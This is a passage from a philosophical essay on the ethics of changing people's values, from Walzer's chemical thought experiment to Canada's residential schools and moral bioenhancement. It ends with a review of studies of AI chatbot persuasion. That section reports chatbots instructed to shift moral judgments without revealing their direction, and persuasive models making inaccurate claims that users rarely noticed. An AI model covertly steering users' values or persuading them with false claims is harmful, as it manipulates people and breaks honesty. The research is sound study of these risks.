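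Kymlicka answers that people can use parts of many cultures only once those parts have entered a shared vocabulary, which people learn through the practices of their own society. The political theorist Alan Patten doubts this. In *Rethinking Culture* (2011), he points out that people from very different backgrounds can have meaningful conversations with little in common. For example, two strangers at a market can work out what each other means from the situation.

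Waldron is probably right that a person doesn't need a single culture to live well. But the villagers' complaint need not depend on needing one. Burning down someone's house wrongs them even if they could live perfectly well in a rented flat. If the villagers have a claim to what they are making together, the ministry can't answer it by showing that other people live happily without anything similar. Waldron's cosmopolitan also has some reason to side with the villagers, because someone who meditates in San Francisco relies on people elsewhere who kept Buddhism going for more than two thousand years.

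His argument does limit what the villagers can demand. If Anka's brother moves to the city and raises his children on a mixture of traditions, he breaks no duty to the village. The villagers can have a claim against outsiders who dismantle their common life even though each of them is free to leave it.

### Cultures that change anyway

Every way of life changes, often because of outsiders. The villagers' religion may have come from a wandering preacher, and half their words for cooking may be foreign. A sceptic could say that the chemical only speeds up the kind of change every culture goes through, and that nobody can specify what the ministry destroyed.

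Patten argues that if a culture were a set of beliefs and values that all its members and nobody else held, hardly any would exist, since members disagree with one another and share many views with outsiders. A culture would also end whenever its members changed their minds about something important. Kymlicka tried to avoid this by distinguishing a culture's *structure* from its *character*, which can change while the structure persists. His example is Quebec, which changed dramatically in the Quiet Revolution of the mid-twentieth century but still had a recognisable Québécois culture afterwards. Patten finds the example promising but complains that Kymlicka never explains how to identify a culture's structure except by looking at its character.

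The distinction also creates a difficulty for Walzer. After the Swedish chemical takes effect, Algerians presumably still speak Arabic and Berber, live in the same towns and think of themselves as Algerian. One could argue that Sweden has changed the character of their culture but not its structure. The village is a clearer case of destruction because it loses the language too.

Patten himself proposes that people share a culture when a common *formative context* has shaped them, roughly the families, schools and other institutions in which they grew up. He calls this the social lineage account. It allows members to disagree about nearly everything, since what they share is where their views came from. It also suggests a way to distinguish the effect of the ministry's chemical from ordinary change. When Quebec changed, people who had grown up in the old Quebec argued about what to keep and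 what to teach their children. After the village dosing, parents pass on the values the ministry gave them. The village has the same families and perhaps the same school, but the ministry has broken the link between what those institutions teach and everything that came before.

Some cases remain borderline. In the grant scheme, parents formed by the village decide what to teach their children, so there is no sudden break, even though the language disappears. The social lineage account therefore supports a weaker objection to the grants than the authorship account does. But the sceptic needs more than borderline cases, since people can recognise that someone has wrecked a friendship even when they can't say exactly when it ended.

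### If only persons matter in the end

The most basic objection is that a community has no experiences. A village doesn't feel lonely or humiliated, although its inhabitants may. Once we have accounted for everything that happens to them, there seems to be no further wrong to the village.

This is a serious problem for the group account. The membership account can accept that only persons matter, because it denies only that we can always assess what happens to them one person at a time. Suppose the ministry doses one villager a month. Neither the first dose nor the hundredth ends the language. At some point too few speakers are left to keep it going, but it would be arbitrary to attribute the whole loss to any one dose. The language matters because of its speakers, who have an interest in keeping it that they can satisfy only together.

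To see whether the community has a claim of its own, we can consider a case in which none of its members has a claim. Imagine that all the villagers, Anka included, learn exactly what the chemical does. They discuss it for a year without pressure from the ministry, and every adult asks for it. The village has no young children. The ministry then supplies the doses.

The ministry bypasses no one's reason without permission and leaves the decision to the villagers. If anyone still has a complaint, it must be the village itself, or perhaps the dead who handed down the religion. The result can feel terrible, but it is hard to believe that the ministry wronged anyone. The loss seems more like the felling of the thousand-year-old tree, which was bad but did not wrong the tree.

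Someone who thinks we can wrong the dead will resist this conclusion. A son who promises his dying mother to keep up the family shrine may wrong her if he sells it. But that claim belongs to a particular dead person and rests on a promise, and a claim of this kind would hold against the villagers at least as much as against the ministry. On the group account, the community must have a claim that neither its living members nor its ancestors hold, and nothing in the village case seems to require one.

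### What scale adds

Dosing an entire people differs from dosing a thousand scattered individuals partly because it leaves nobody in the community with the old values. If the ministry doses one man in a town, his neighbours notice. They can complain for him, look after his books and teach his children what he would have taught them. When everyone changes at once, nobody inside the community is in a position to object or restore what it had. Any mistake in the new values also becomes harder to find, because the people who would have spotted it now hold those values.

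Outsiders may help up to a point. A foreign scholar may have recorded the village's prayers, and refugees from Algeria may keep its politics alive in Marseille. That safeguard disappears if the chemical reaches everyone. Walzer raises a similar worry when he argues against replacing separate states with one global political arena. Politics there would probably still be brutal at times, he says, but there would be no political refuge and no examples of political alternatives left. He calls this a prudential reason and treats it separately from the loss to members of communities. It should trouble a convinced social democrat too, because if every country became Sweden, Swedes who began to doubt their institutions would have nowhere to look for alternatives.

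C. S. Lewis, the writer and literary scholar, worried more about the people who do the choosing. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. Earlier generations also tried to shape their children, but their tools were weak and the children could rebel. Lewis imagines "Conditioners" who have the science to make their successors into whatever they like. He compares traditional teachers, who pass on values that bind them too, to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

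Walzer's Swedes aren't quite Conditioners, because they believe in social democracy and live by it. But they have the Conditioners' power, and the Algerians depend on the Swedes' good judgment. If the next Swedish government had worse ideas and more of the chemical, the Algerians could not defend themselves any better.

This concern about power doesn't depend on community. Suppose a million strangers around the world, with nothing in common, each drink a dose of the chemical. In one version a million poisoners act independently, and in the other a single office chooses the new values for all the victims. Each victim suffers the same individual wrong in both versions, and neither ends a common life. Yet the single office seems to add something bad, because a few officials have decided what a million people will care about. So mass value change is alarming partly because it involves a political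 wrong that neither Walzer's argument nor the individualist's reply describes very well.

### Canada's residential schools

Several governments have tried to end a people's way of life by changing its children, though none has had the chemical. For more than a century, Canada funded residential schools for Indigenous children, most of them run by churches. The schools took children from their families and commonly punished them for speaking their own languages. In 1920 Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Department of Indian Affairs, told a parliamentary committee that the government's object was to continue until it had absorbed every Indian in Canada into the body politic.

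In its 2015 report, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada estimated that at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children had passed through the schools. It had confirmed about 3,200 deaths by then, and the government and the schools had not recorded the child's name in just under a third of these cases. Former students had made nearly 38,000 claims for injuries from physical and sexual abuse under the settlement that created the commission. The commission also reported that the share of Indigenous people with an Indigenous first language fell from 26 per cent in the 1996 census to 14.5 per cent in 2011, although the schools were not the only cause.

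The commission concluded that the schools were a central part of a policy best described as "cultural genocide", the destruction of the structures and practices "that allow the group to continue as a group". It distinguished this from physical genocide, the mass killing of a group's members, and biological genocide, the destruction of its capacity to reproduce. Governments commit cultural genocide by seizing land, banning languages and spiritual practices, persecuting spiritual leaders and, most importantly here, disrupting families so that parents can't pass their values on.

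An individualist can condemn nearly everything that happened inside the schools without mentioning a people. A teacher who beats a child for speaking Cree wrongs that child in the same way as a teacher who beats a child for anything else. Hunger, sexual abuse and deaths from tuberculosis in overcrowded dormitories were among the worst wrongs, and they are terrible whether or not the victim can reason and whatever they do to the victim's values. Older children already had some values that the schools tried to destroy through fear, but the youngest had hardly begun to form any, so the rational agency account is harder to apply to them.

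The individualist leaves something out, and we can see this by imagining that the schools had been kind. The children eat well, nobody hits them, they come home for the holidays, and their parents have agreed to send them because the government has closed every other school. The teachers love the children and bring them up to think for themselves, in English, as Christians. The government still wants no Cree or Inuit to be left in three generations. Most of the individual wrongs would be gone, but the government would still be doing much of what the commission called cultural genocide. Parents would lose the chance to raise their children in a shared way of life, and a grandmother who never attended a school would, like Anka, have fewer and fewer people to talk to.

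The membership account explains that complaint, but on its own it is a poor guide to what was wrong with the schools. Describing an abused six-year-old chiefly as a lost speaker of Cree leaves out most of what people did to her. She would have had the same claim to safety if her language had been thriving, or if she had never wanted to speak it.

The real history also gives the group account better evidence than the imaginary village does. The Crown signed treaties with many First Nations, and the commission counted ending those treaties among the policy's central goals. A treaty is an agreement between bodies that can make decisions and keep commitments over generations. When one of them breaks it, we naturally say that it has wronged the other, much as a company wrongs another by breaking a contract. Members of a First Nation today can demand that Canada keep a treaty signed in the 1870s,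 before any of them was born. A nation with a broken treaty is therefore the most plausible candidate for a community with a claim of its own against the people who tried to end its way of life, though one can still say that the claim matters only because of what it does for living people.

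## Can a better outcome or later approval justify the change?

The officials and clergy who ran Canada's residential schools usually claimed to be doing the children good. The schools were so brutal that we can reject this claim without asking whether, if true, it would have excused them. That question is harder to avoid in Walzer's example, because he stipulates that the Swedes' chemical makes life in Algeria much better.

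Sweden's defenders can say that the chemical secures people's rights, above all women's rights, without killing anyone. They can also point out that every Algerian approves of the change afterwards.

### Rights at no cost in lives

Leila would gain a great deal. She could inherit as much as Samir and leave her husband without his permission, and so could every Algerian girl born after her. Walzer says that any extra enjoyment of rights "probably wouldn't balance the costs of the fighting anyway", but the chemical involves no fighting.

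Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, will find it hard to object to the change. They can count the end of the old culture as a bad result and worry that the next government to use the chemical will have worse aims, but we can always imagine benefits large enough to outweigh both. Gerald Dworkin, discussing Mill's defence of liberty in *Paternalism*, similarly argues that utilitarian reasons can establish a presumption against interfering with people for their own good, but not an absolute ban.

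Consequentialists who care only about how happy people feel have to accept more than the Swedish chemical. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses the philosopher Richard Arneson's imagined pill, which would replace his present desires with a taste for things like mindless work and watching television. If subjective well-being is all that matters, Arneson should take the pill, as long as he gains more from his new desires than he loses on his old ones. Similarly, if another chemical would make people slightly happier as subjects of an absolute king, the Swedes should put that chemical in Algeria's water instead of the first one, and then drink it themselves.

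A consequentialist who cares about rights as well as happiness can avoid this problem but faces a similar one. Some men in Sweden still beat their wives, and a small dose of a drug in Stockholm's water might stop them. Anyone who wants to minimise rights violations would have to take that proposal seriously.

On the other view, rights limit what Sweden may do, even to protect rights. Someone who holds this view has to tell Leila that she must go on living under an unjust family law although the Swedes have a drug that would end it. Suppose the generals are about to drug all twenty million Algerians into piety, and Sweden can stop them only by drugging ten million first. A strict limit forbids this, which can look perverse because Sweden's intervention would halve the number of people whose minds are violated.

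These are real drawbacks, but the first is smaller than it looks. Sweden can still offer Leila asylum or pressure the generals, and the chemical would protect her rights only by taking away her own case for reform. Nobody has asked her whether she would accept that.

### When the regime is about to commit a massacre

The limit is harder to defend if the regime is about to kill 50,000 members of a religious minority. Sweden could save nearly all of them by invading, but the invasion would kill 5,000 other people. The chemical would save them without killing anyone. Walzer's exceptions permit the invasion, and it seems strange to allow that but forbid the chemical.

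Walzer says that breaking into a community takes something valuable from its members "unless it rescues them from massacre, enslavement, or expulsion". That exception does not clearly permit the chemical, which, unlike an army, would take religion and politics from all twenty million Algerians. Even the minority it rescued would lose the religion they were about to die for. On the membership account, the regime forfeits its protection by planning a massacre, but Samir and Leila have done nothing to forfeit theirs.

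Still, the 5,000 dead would lose their part in the common life along with everything else, so a defender of the membership account can't simply call the invasion milder. We can compare the two from Samir's position before anyone knows who will die. His risk of dying in the invasion is 5,000 in 20 million, or 1 in 4,000. If he would accept that risk to avoid the certain loss of his religion and politics, the invasion is less bad for him than the chemical, and many religious people would accept a much greater risk. A conscript on the border, whose risk is higher, might reasonably choose the chemical. If the invasion killed five million people, Samir's risk would be one in four, and he might choose the chemical too.

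The rational agency account leads to a similar answer. An individualist who accepts that armies may cause some innocent deaths can't rule out the chemical in principle. The massacre stops because the killers change their minds. Samir's conversion contributes nothing to that, so Sweden isn't using his mind as a tool. His conversion is a side effect of using the water supply, just as a bystander's death is a side effect of shelling a barracks. The harm still has to be proportionate, and there must be no less harmful way to stop the killing.

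Both accounts therefore give Sweden good reason to prefer the invasion if it would kill 5,000 people. If it would kill millions, both could permit the chemical, unless their defenders treat the right as absolute. Sweden would still owe the Algerians an honest explanation of what it had done if it used the chemical, and an antidote if one existed.

The answer changes if Sweden can limit the drug to the perpetrators, for example by dosing the water tank of the 2,000 militiamen who have orders to do the killing. Rescuers may kill a man who is about to commit murder if nothing less will stop him, so it seems they may also do something to him that most people would prefer to death. He can avoid the drug by putting down his rifle. A few militiamen might rather die than lose their faith, but they can't expect their victims to die because of that preference.

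The rescuers should still do no more than they need to. If a sleeping draught would stop the militiamen, Sweden shouldn't change their views on taxation and prayer. The argument also doesn't apply to men already in prison. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* notes that forcing treatment on psychopaths can seem especially compelling because the state already punishes them. The state may restrain a prisoner's conduct, but it doesn't follow that it may change his values.

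Drugging the generals raises a different problem, because they would become social democrats while still in command of the country and could impose a Swedish-style constitution by decree. The individualist would have little to add to what we said about the militiamen, since only the generals would have been drugged. A defender of the membership account would have a strong objection, because Sweden would have determined Algeria's institutions by drugging a dozen people. On that account, the generals would have to call off the massacre and then give up power so that other Algerians could decide what came next.

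### Everyone approves afterwards

Sweden's second defence is that Samir is glad of the change. To test this, suppose Algeria's generals have a *reverse chemical* that turns Swedes into devout supporters of a religious dictatorship. They put it in Stockholm's water, and the next morning the Swedes, including the women, are grateful. If later approval justifies what Sweden did, it also justifies this, and it would justify the two governments converting each other's citizens every year, since everyone would approve each time.

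Approval is evidence for a change only if people would be less likely to approve of a bad one. A surgeon's satisfied patients are evidence that the surgeon is good because the patients of a bad surgeon complain. With the chemical, approval is almost certain whether the change is good or bad, so learning that Samir approves should not affect our opinion of the change.

Samir's case differs from that of the clerk whose employer forged his request for a transfer to Oslo, because the Swedes gave Samir the values he now uses to judge what they did. The employer didn't choose the clerk's opinion of Oslo, so the clerk's happiness there is some evidence that the move was good for him. The clerk can also forgive the forgery, but that wouldn't show that the employer had a right to sign, since there would then be nothing to forgive. Samir may forgive the Swedes too, but he would want to because of the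 values they gave him.

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines the thought "you'll be glad I did it" in parents' decisions for their children. She retells a story about an old circus clown who blesses his father for breaking his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. She also discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her.

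Howard thinks later approval can count for something. All our values have causes, and a child who comes to love the piano after years of compulsory lessons may have good reasons of her own for being glad. Howard proposes considering the attitudes the person would have under every relevant alternative. Samir's attitudes don't favor either option, because he will be glad of the chemical if the Swedes use it and glad that they left him alone if they don't. Leila's case is different because, if left alone, she won't be glad that the generals stayed in power. But she may still be glad to have kept her religion, and the Swedes can't treat her anger at the regime as support for the chemical.

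Howard also discusses what the philosopher Jon Elster calls adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously to fit the few options they have. A defender of Sweden could argue that many Algerian women may accept the family law only because they see no way out of it, whereas after the chemical they approve of a life with more options. That is a good reason to distrust their contentment under the generals, but it doesn't support trusting the approval the chemical causes. To find out what these women want, someone would have to give them the options without altering their values.

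### Whose values should decide?

The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about *transformative experiences*, such as becoming a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, people who have one learn what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and their core preferences change. Samir can't know what life without his faith would be like for him, so he is badly placed to compare the two lives in advance. But the Swedes can't claim that he would choose the chemical if he understood it, because the understanding they have in mind comes with the new values.

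Public policy raises a milder version of this problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing any options, and propose that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, recognises that the nudge sometimes produces people's later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy either way.

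Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to repair the test. He thinks of a person as a series of selves with different values. The self making a decision should act for all of them, by taking a weighted average of how much each values the outcome. A nudge is legitimate only if these averages favour it both before and after it happens.

Pettigrew illustrates this with someone who doesn't want children. He now values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts, he will come to value life as a parent at 128. Suppose he gives his present self three times the weight of his later self. Life as a parent then scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. If he doesn't adopt, his values won't change, so the child-free life scores 12. A nudge towards adoption would pass the test, even though he currently prefers not to adopt.

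Suppose we use these numbers for Samir, so that he values the old Algeria at 12, and social democracy at 8 before the chemical and 128 after it. The chemical is then alarmingly easy to justify. Social democracy scores higher than the old Algeria if 8 + 120*w* is greater than 12, so the weight *w* given to Samir's later self only has to be slightly more than 1/30. If Samir gave his later self even less weight, the Swedes could make the chemical stronger, so that he valued social democracy at 1,000.

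Pettigrew has two ways to resist this. First, he thinks people need not give any weight to the values of a self they find morally abhorrent. If Samir finds his secular later self abhorrent, social democracy scores only 8, and using the chemical is not justified. But this protects him only because his convictions are strong. A neighbour who finds social democracy merely unappealing would have to give her later self's values some weight, and using the chemical on her might be justified.

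The second reply is more convincing. Pettigrew considers people who haven't decided how much weight to give their later selves. He thinks a government shouldn't nudge them towards ends they wouldn't have chosen, even if they later endorse those ends, because this would give governments the power to shape what their citizens care about. He compares such nudging to compulsory party propaganda in schools. His objection applies more strongly to a foreign government that uses a drug.

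In LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves*, Pettigrew compares the present self to the head of a university department, a job colleagues take in turns. The head may favour her own projects a little but has to consider her colleagues. Sweden acts on Samir from outside, more like a rival university that replaces the department's staff overnight and then reports the new staff's support for the change as the department's.

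Consent in advance avoids these difficulties. Dworkin recalls how Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release when he heard the Sirens. The crew may refuse his later pleas because he authorised them to while his judgment was clear. Suppose that Leila, tired of being afraid, asks a Swedish doctor for a dose. She makes the request with the values she is about to lose, so the chemical can't have produced it. Her request also gives the doctor permission, and later approval would come too late to do that. If she regrets the dose, the doctor may have advised her badly without wronging her. But Leila can give permission only for herself. The doctor should also make sure that nobody has threatened her and that she knows how little anyone can tell her about the result.

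### Moral bioenhancement

The chemical case is close to a real debate about *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs or other biomedical methods to make people morally better. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that technology has given people the power to cause catastrophes, through climate change and weapons of mass destruction, and that human moral capacities are not good enough to keep us safe. They want researchers to look for biomedical ways to improve those capacities. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reports that Persson and Savulescu think there would be strong reasons to make a safe method "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it.

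No such method exists, and one may be hard to develop. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* points out that brain stimulation affects particular capacities, not moral behaviour in general. More empathy may make people kinder to their own group but harsher towards outsiders, which would not help prevent a nuclear war.

The bioethicist John Harris objects that people who can't choose wrongly aren't really choosing well. He defends our "freedom to fall", a phrase he borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. In *How to Be Good* (2016), he argues that moral bioenhancement would undermine moral reasoning. He also criticizes the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to commit an atrocity.

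Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that effective enhancement would presuppose moral reasoning, and that the God Machine would leave people with extensive freedom. They think preventing harm to victims justifies the loss of freedom. This is a reasonable defence of the machine because, like the drug in the militia's water tank, it stops people only when they are about to do something terrible. It is a weaker defence of a compulsory drug, which would change millions of people who were never going to hurt anyone. The philosopher Vojin Rakić accepts moral bioenhancement but wants it to be voluntary, so that people can still act morally on purpose.

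Parker Crutchfield extends the case for compulsion in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019). He argues that *if* moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and the government should carry it out without telling people. He thinks a secret programme would serve utility, liberty, equality and even autonomy better than an open one. Part of the attraction is that a secret programme, unlike an open one, would not have to force or punish people who refuse, because people can't refuse a drug they don't know about.

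One reply is that a secret programme avoids refusals only by taking away the chance to refuse, which is hardly a gain in liberty. Crutchfield's claim is conditional, so it can also be used to argue against compulsory enhancement. If compulsory enhancement would have to be secret, and secretly drugging a population is intolerable, then enhancement should not be compulsory.

Harris and Rakić worry about what happens to a person's freedom and moral reasoning, so their objections would apply to a single patient as much as to a nation. Other objections concern the public's right to decide, because citizens can't debate, monitor or repeal a programme they have never heard of. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public, and Crutchfield's programme seems to fail that test. Walzer would presumably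 object too, since he calls his argument a defence of politics and complains that utilitarians usually address their advice to real or imaginary bureaucrats.

*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* sorts the debate into six topics, including the feasibility of enhancement, its effects on individual freedom, its effects on groups, and whether people could agree on what it should do. It does not list who is entitled to decide as a separate topic, but people could agree completely on what makes someone moral and still disagree about whether officials may act on it.

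The two kinds of objection need different remedies. Suppose a country debates an open, compulsory programme for a year and approves it in a fair referendum. That answers the complaint about the public's right to decide, but not Harris's objection or that of a woman who voted no and has to take the drug anyway. Suppose instead that officials secretly add the version that only improves reasoning to the water supply. Each person has less to complain about, but the public has still had no say. The officials can't fix this with a later referendum if the drug also makes people approve of the drug.

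## How far can AI systems change what people value?

No existing drug can turn people into social democrats or reliably make them morally better. Conversation is a much weaker tool than such a drug would be, but AI systems have made it cheap, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Researchers have measured in several experiments how far such conversations change people's minds.

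Most of these experiments measure opinions, such as whether someone agrees with a policy, and a few measure moral judgments about particular cases. Values are harder to measure. If a chatbot talked Samir out of supporting a Friday closing law, a survey would record a change of opinion, but he might value common prayer as much as before.

### Ratings of moral cases

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim to have changed values themselves. They tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly or a teacher hitting a sleepy pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated each case from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. In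 four rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. In the other four, a different chatbot made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

The persuading chatbot was given the participant's first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above five, citing, for example, the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under, and for strictness if it was below five, citing, for example, foreseeable harm or better alternatives. If the rating was exactly five, it chose a direction at random. It was instructed to use questions and comparisons, aim for a modest change and never reveal which way it was pushing.

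Forty-seven participants rated the cases again 14 to 16 days later. All of them had heard the chatbot argue for leniency about at least one case. Their average rating of those cases fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 right after it, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Twenty-six had also heard the chatbot argue for strictness, and their average rating of those cases rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. The average for the control cases went from 5.58 to 5.55 to 5.38, which was not a statistically significant change.

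The conversations moved ratings by between half a point and one and a quarter points on a nine-point scale. Teng and colleagues also report Cohen's *d*, which divides a change by a measure of how much the ratings vary. It ranges from 0.735 to 1.576 straight after the conversations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. But they sorted the cases by their first rating, which makes the ratings within each group more alike and can inflate *d*.

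The data don't establish the further claim in the paper's abstract that the effect grew over the two weeks, because ratings at the follow-up did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation. The claim that the whole effect lasted is also doubtful, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and this chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle. Control ratings that began above five had also fallen by the follow-up, even though no chatbot had argued about those cases, so some of the lasting shift towards leniency would probably have happened anyway. The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger, because the control ratings hardly moved in five minutes.

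The control chatbot didn't discuss the cases at all, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a friend or a leaflet would have influenced participants as much. The experiment also doesn't show that participants were unaware of the influence. The paper bases that conclusion on their finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but someone could notice that a chatbot was arguing for leniency and think no less of it.

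The biggest question is whether participants' values changed. A participant who judges the manager less harshly may care about fairness as much as before, and have only realised that the manager might have been under pressure from his family. The researchers also chose cases that earlier raters had placed near the middle of the scale, to leave room for movement in both directions, so the results are weak evidence about firmly held convictions. And participants' views on punishment hardly followed their views on immorality. A small overall shift in punishment ratings straight after the conversations was gone two weeks later, though by then ratings were higher for the cases where the chatbot had argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot was instructed to target immorality, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment. That may be so, but a change in someone's values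 ought to affect several kinds of judgment. A better test would be whether participants judged new cases of favouritism differently, or treated their own relatives differently at work.

### Political opinions

The evidence on political opinions is much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that a system combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those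 who initially disagreed by 26.5.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. Smaller studies had not found this difference, so the size of the experiment matters.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people do at the same task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

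| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It did not make them significantly more persuasive. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

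The last of the four experiments measured real donations, though the stakes were low. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. On average, people who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The larger donations don't necessarily reflect a change in values, because the AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Someone who already cared about children could give more after learning that the money would help them.

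The results have limits. The participants were paid volunteers, and they were strangers to the people trying to persuade them. A friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than a debater. All the conversations were in writing, which suits a language model.

### Facts, personal tailoring and falsehoods

The 2025 experiments tested a common worry, that AI will persuade by working out each person's weak points. Researchers gave the models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender, party and similar details. This tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. That result is in tension with a smaller 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 out-argued people when it had personal information about its opponent. The larger experiments are better evidence about this kind of tailoring, but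 they didn't test what a chatbot could do with years of someone's private conversations.

The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Giving people plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that address people's values or experiences more directly did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences without judging them.

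This suggests that the conversations mostly changed what people believed about a policy, and had much less effect on what they ultimately cared about. The inference is tentative because the experiments didn't measure values, but it fits the 2026 results, in which human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or open questions were no more successful than those who relied on facts.

AI's advantage over people also seems to come from the quantity of information. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished. These limits had other effects too, such as making the conversation less enjoyable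 for participants, so the test doesn't prove that the number of claims fully explains the AI's advantage. But across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

The models' claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model trying to produce as many facts as possible gets more of them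 wrong.

Participants in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". An inaccurate claim was about as persuasive as an accurate one.

### How long the effects last

The 2025 researchers contacted some participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, the 2026 team asked 2,782 participants to rate the same policies again, between five and ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither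 the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

An effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is surprising that a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes still had any effect after most of a year. Because the effect lasted, it is unlikely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, so the result calls for some caution.

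This evidence doesn't show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every day. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or they might soon level off once people have heard all the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. It may be the most important one for anyone interested in values, since people usually acquire values over years.

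### Influence without an attempt to persuade

In all the experiments so far, someone told the AI to change people's minds. Most people use AI for other things, such as writing an email or an essay, and the AI might influence them in passing.

The best-known experiment on this is by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that only suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it up to favour one side. These people's posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

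*Reactive Writers* (2026) looks at how this happens, using 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. The assistant's suggestions often supplied the ideas that people went on to develop, and the writers did not notice the influence. A person who has just written three paragraphs in support of an idea might come to agree with it. People may also keep suggested text without agreeing with it, and readers may then get a wrong idea of what they think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates this kind of effect, which may leave the writer's actual opinions unchanged.

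The slant in the social media experiment was deliberate, so the experiment can't show that ordinary assistants move people's opinions. To do that, they would have to lean one way without anyone asking them to. *IssueBench* (2025) tests for such a lean with almost 2.5 million prompts, which combine 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help. Researchers can use the prompts to find out whether a model tends to write for or against, say, regulating AI. They would still need experiments with people to find out whether users pick up the model's lean.

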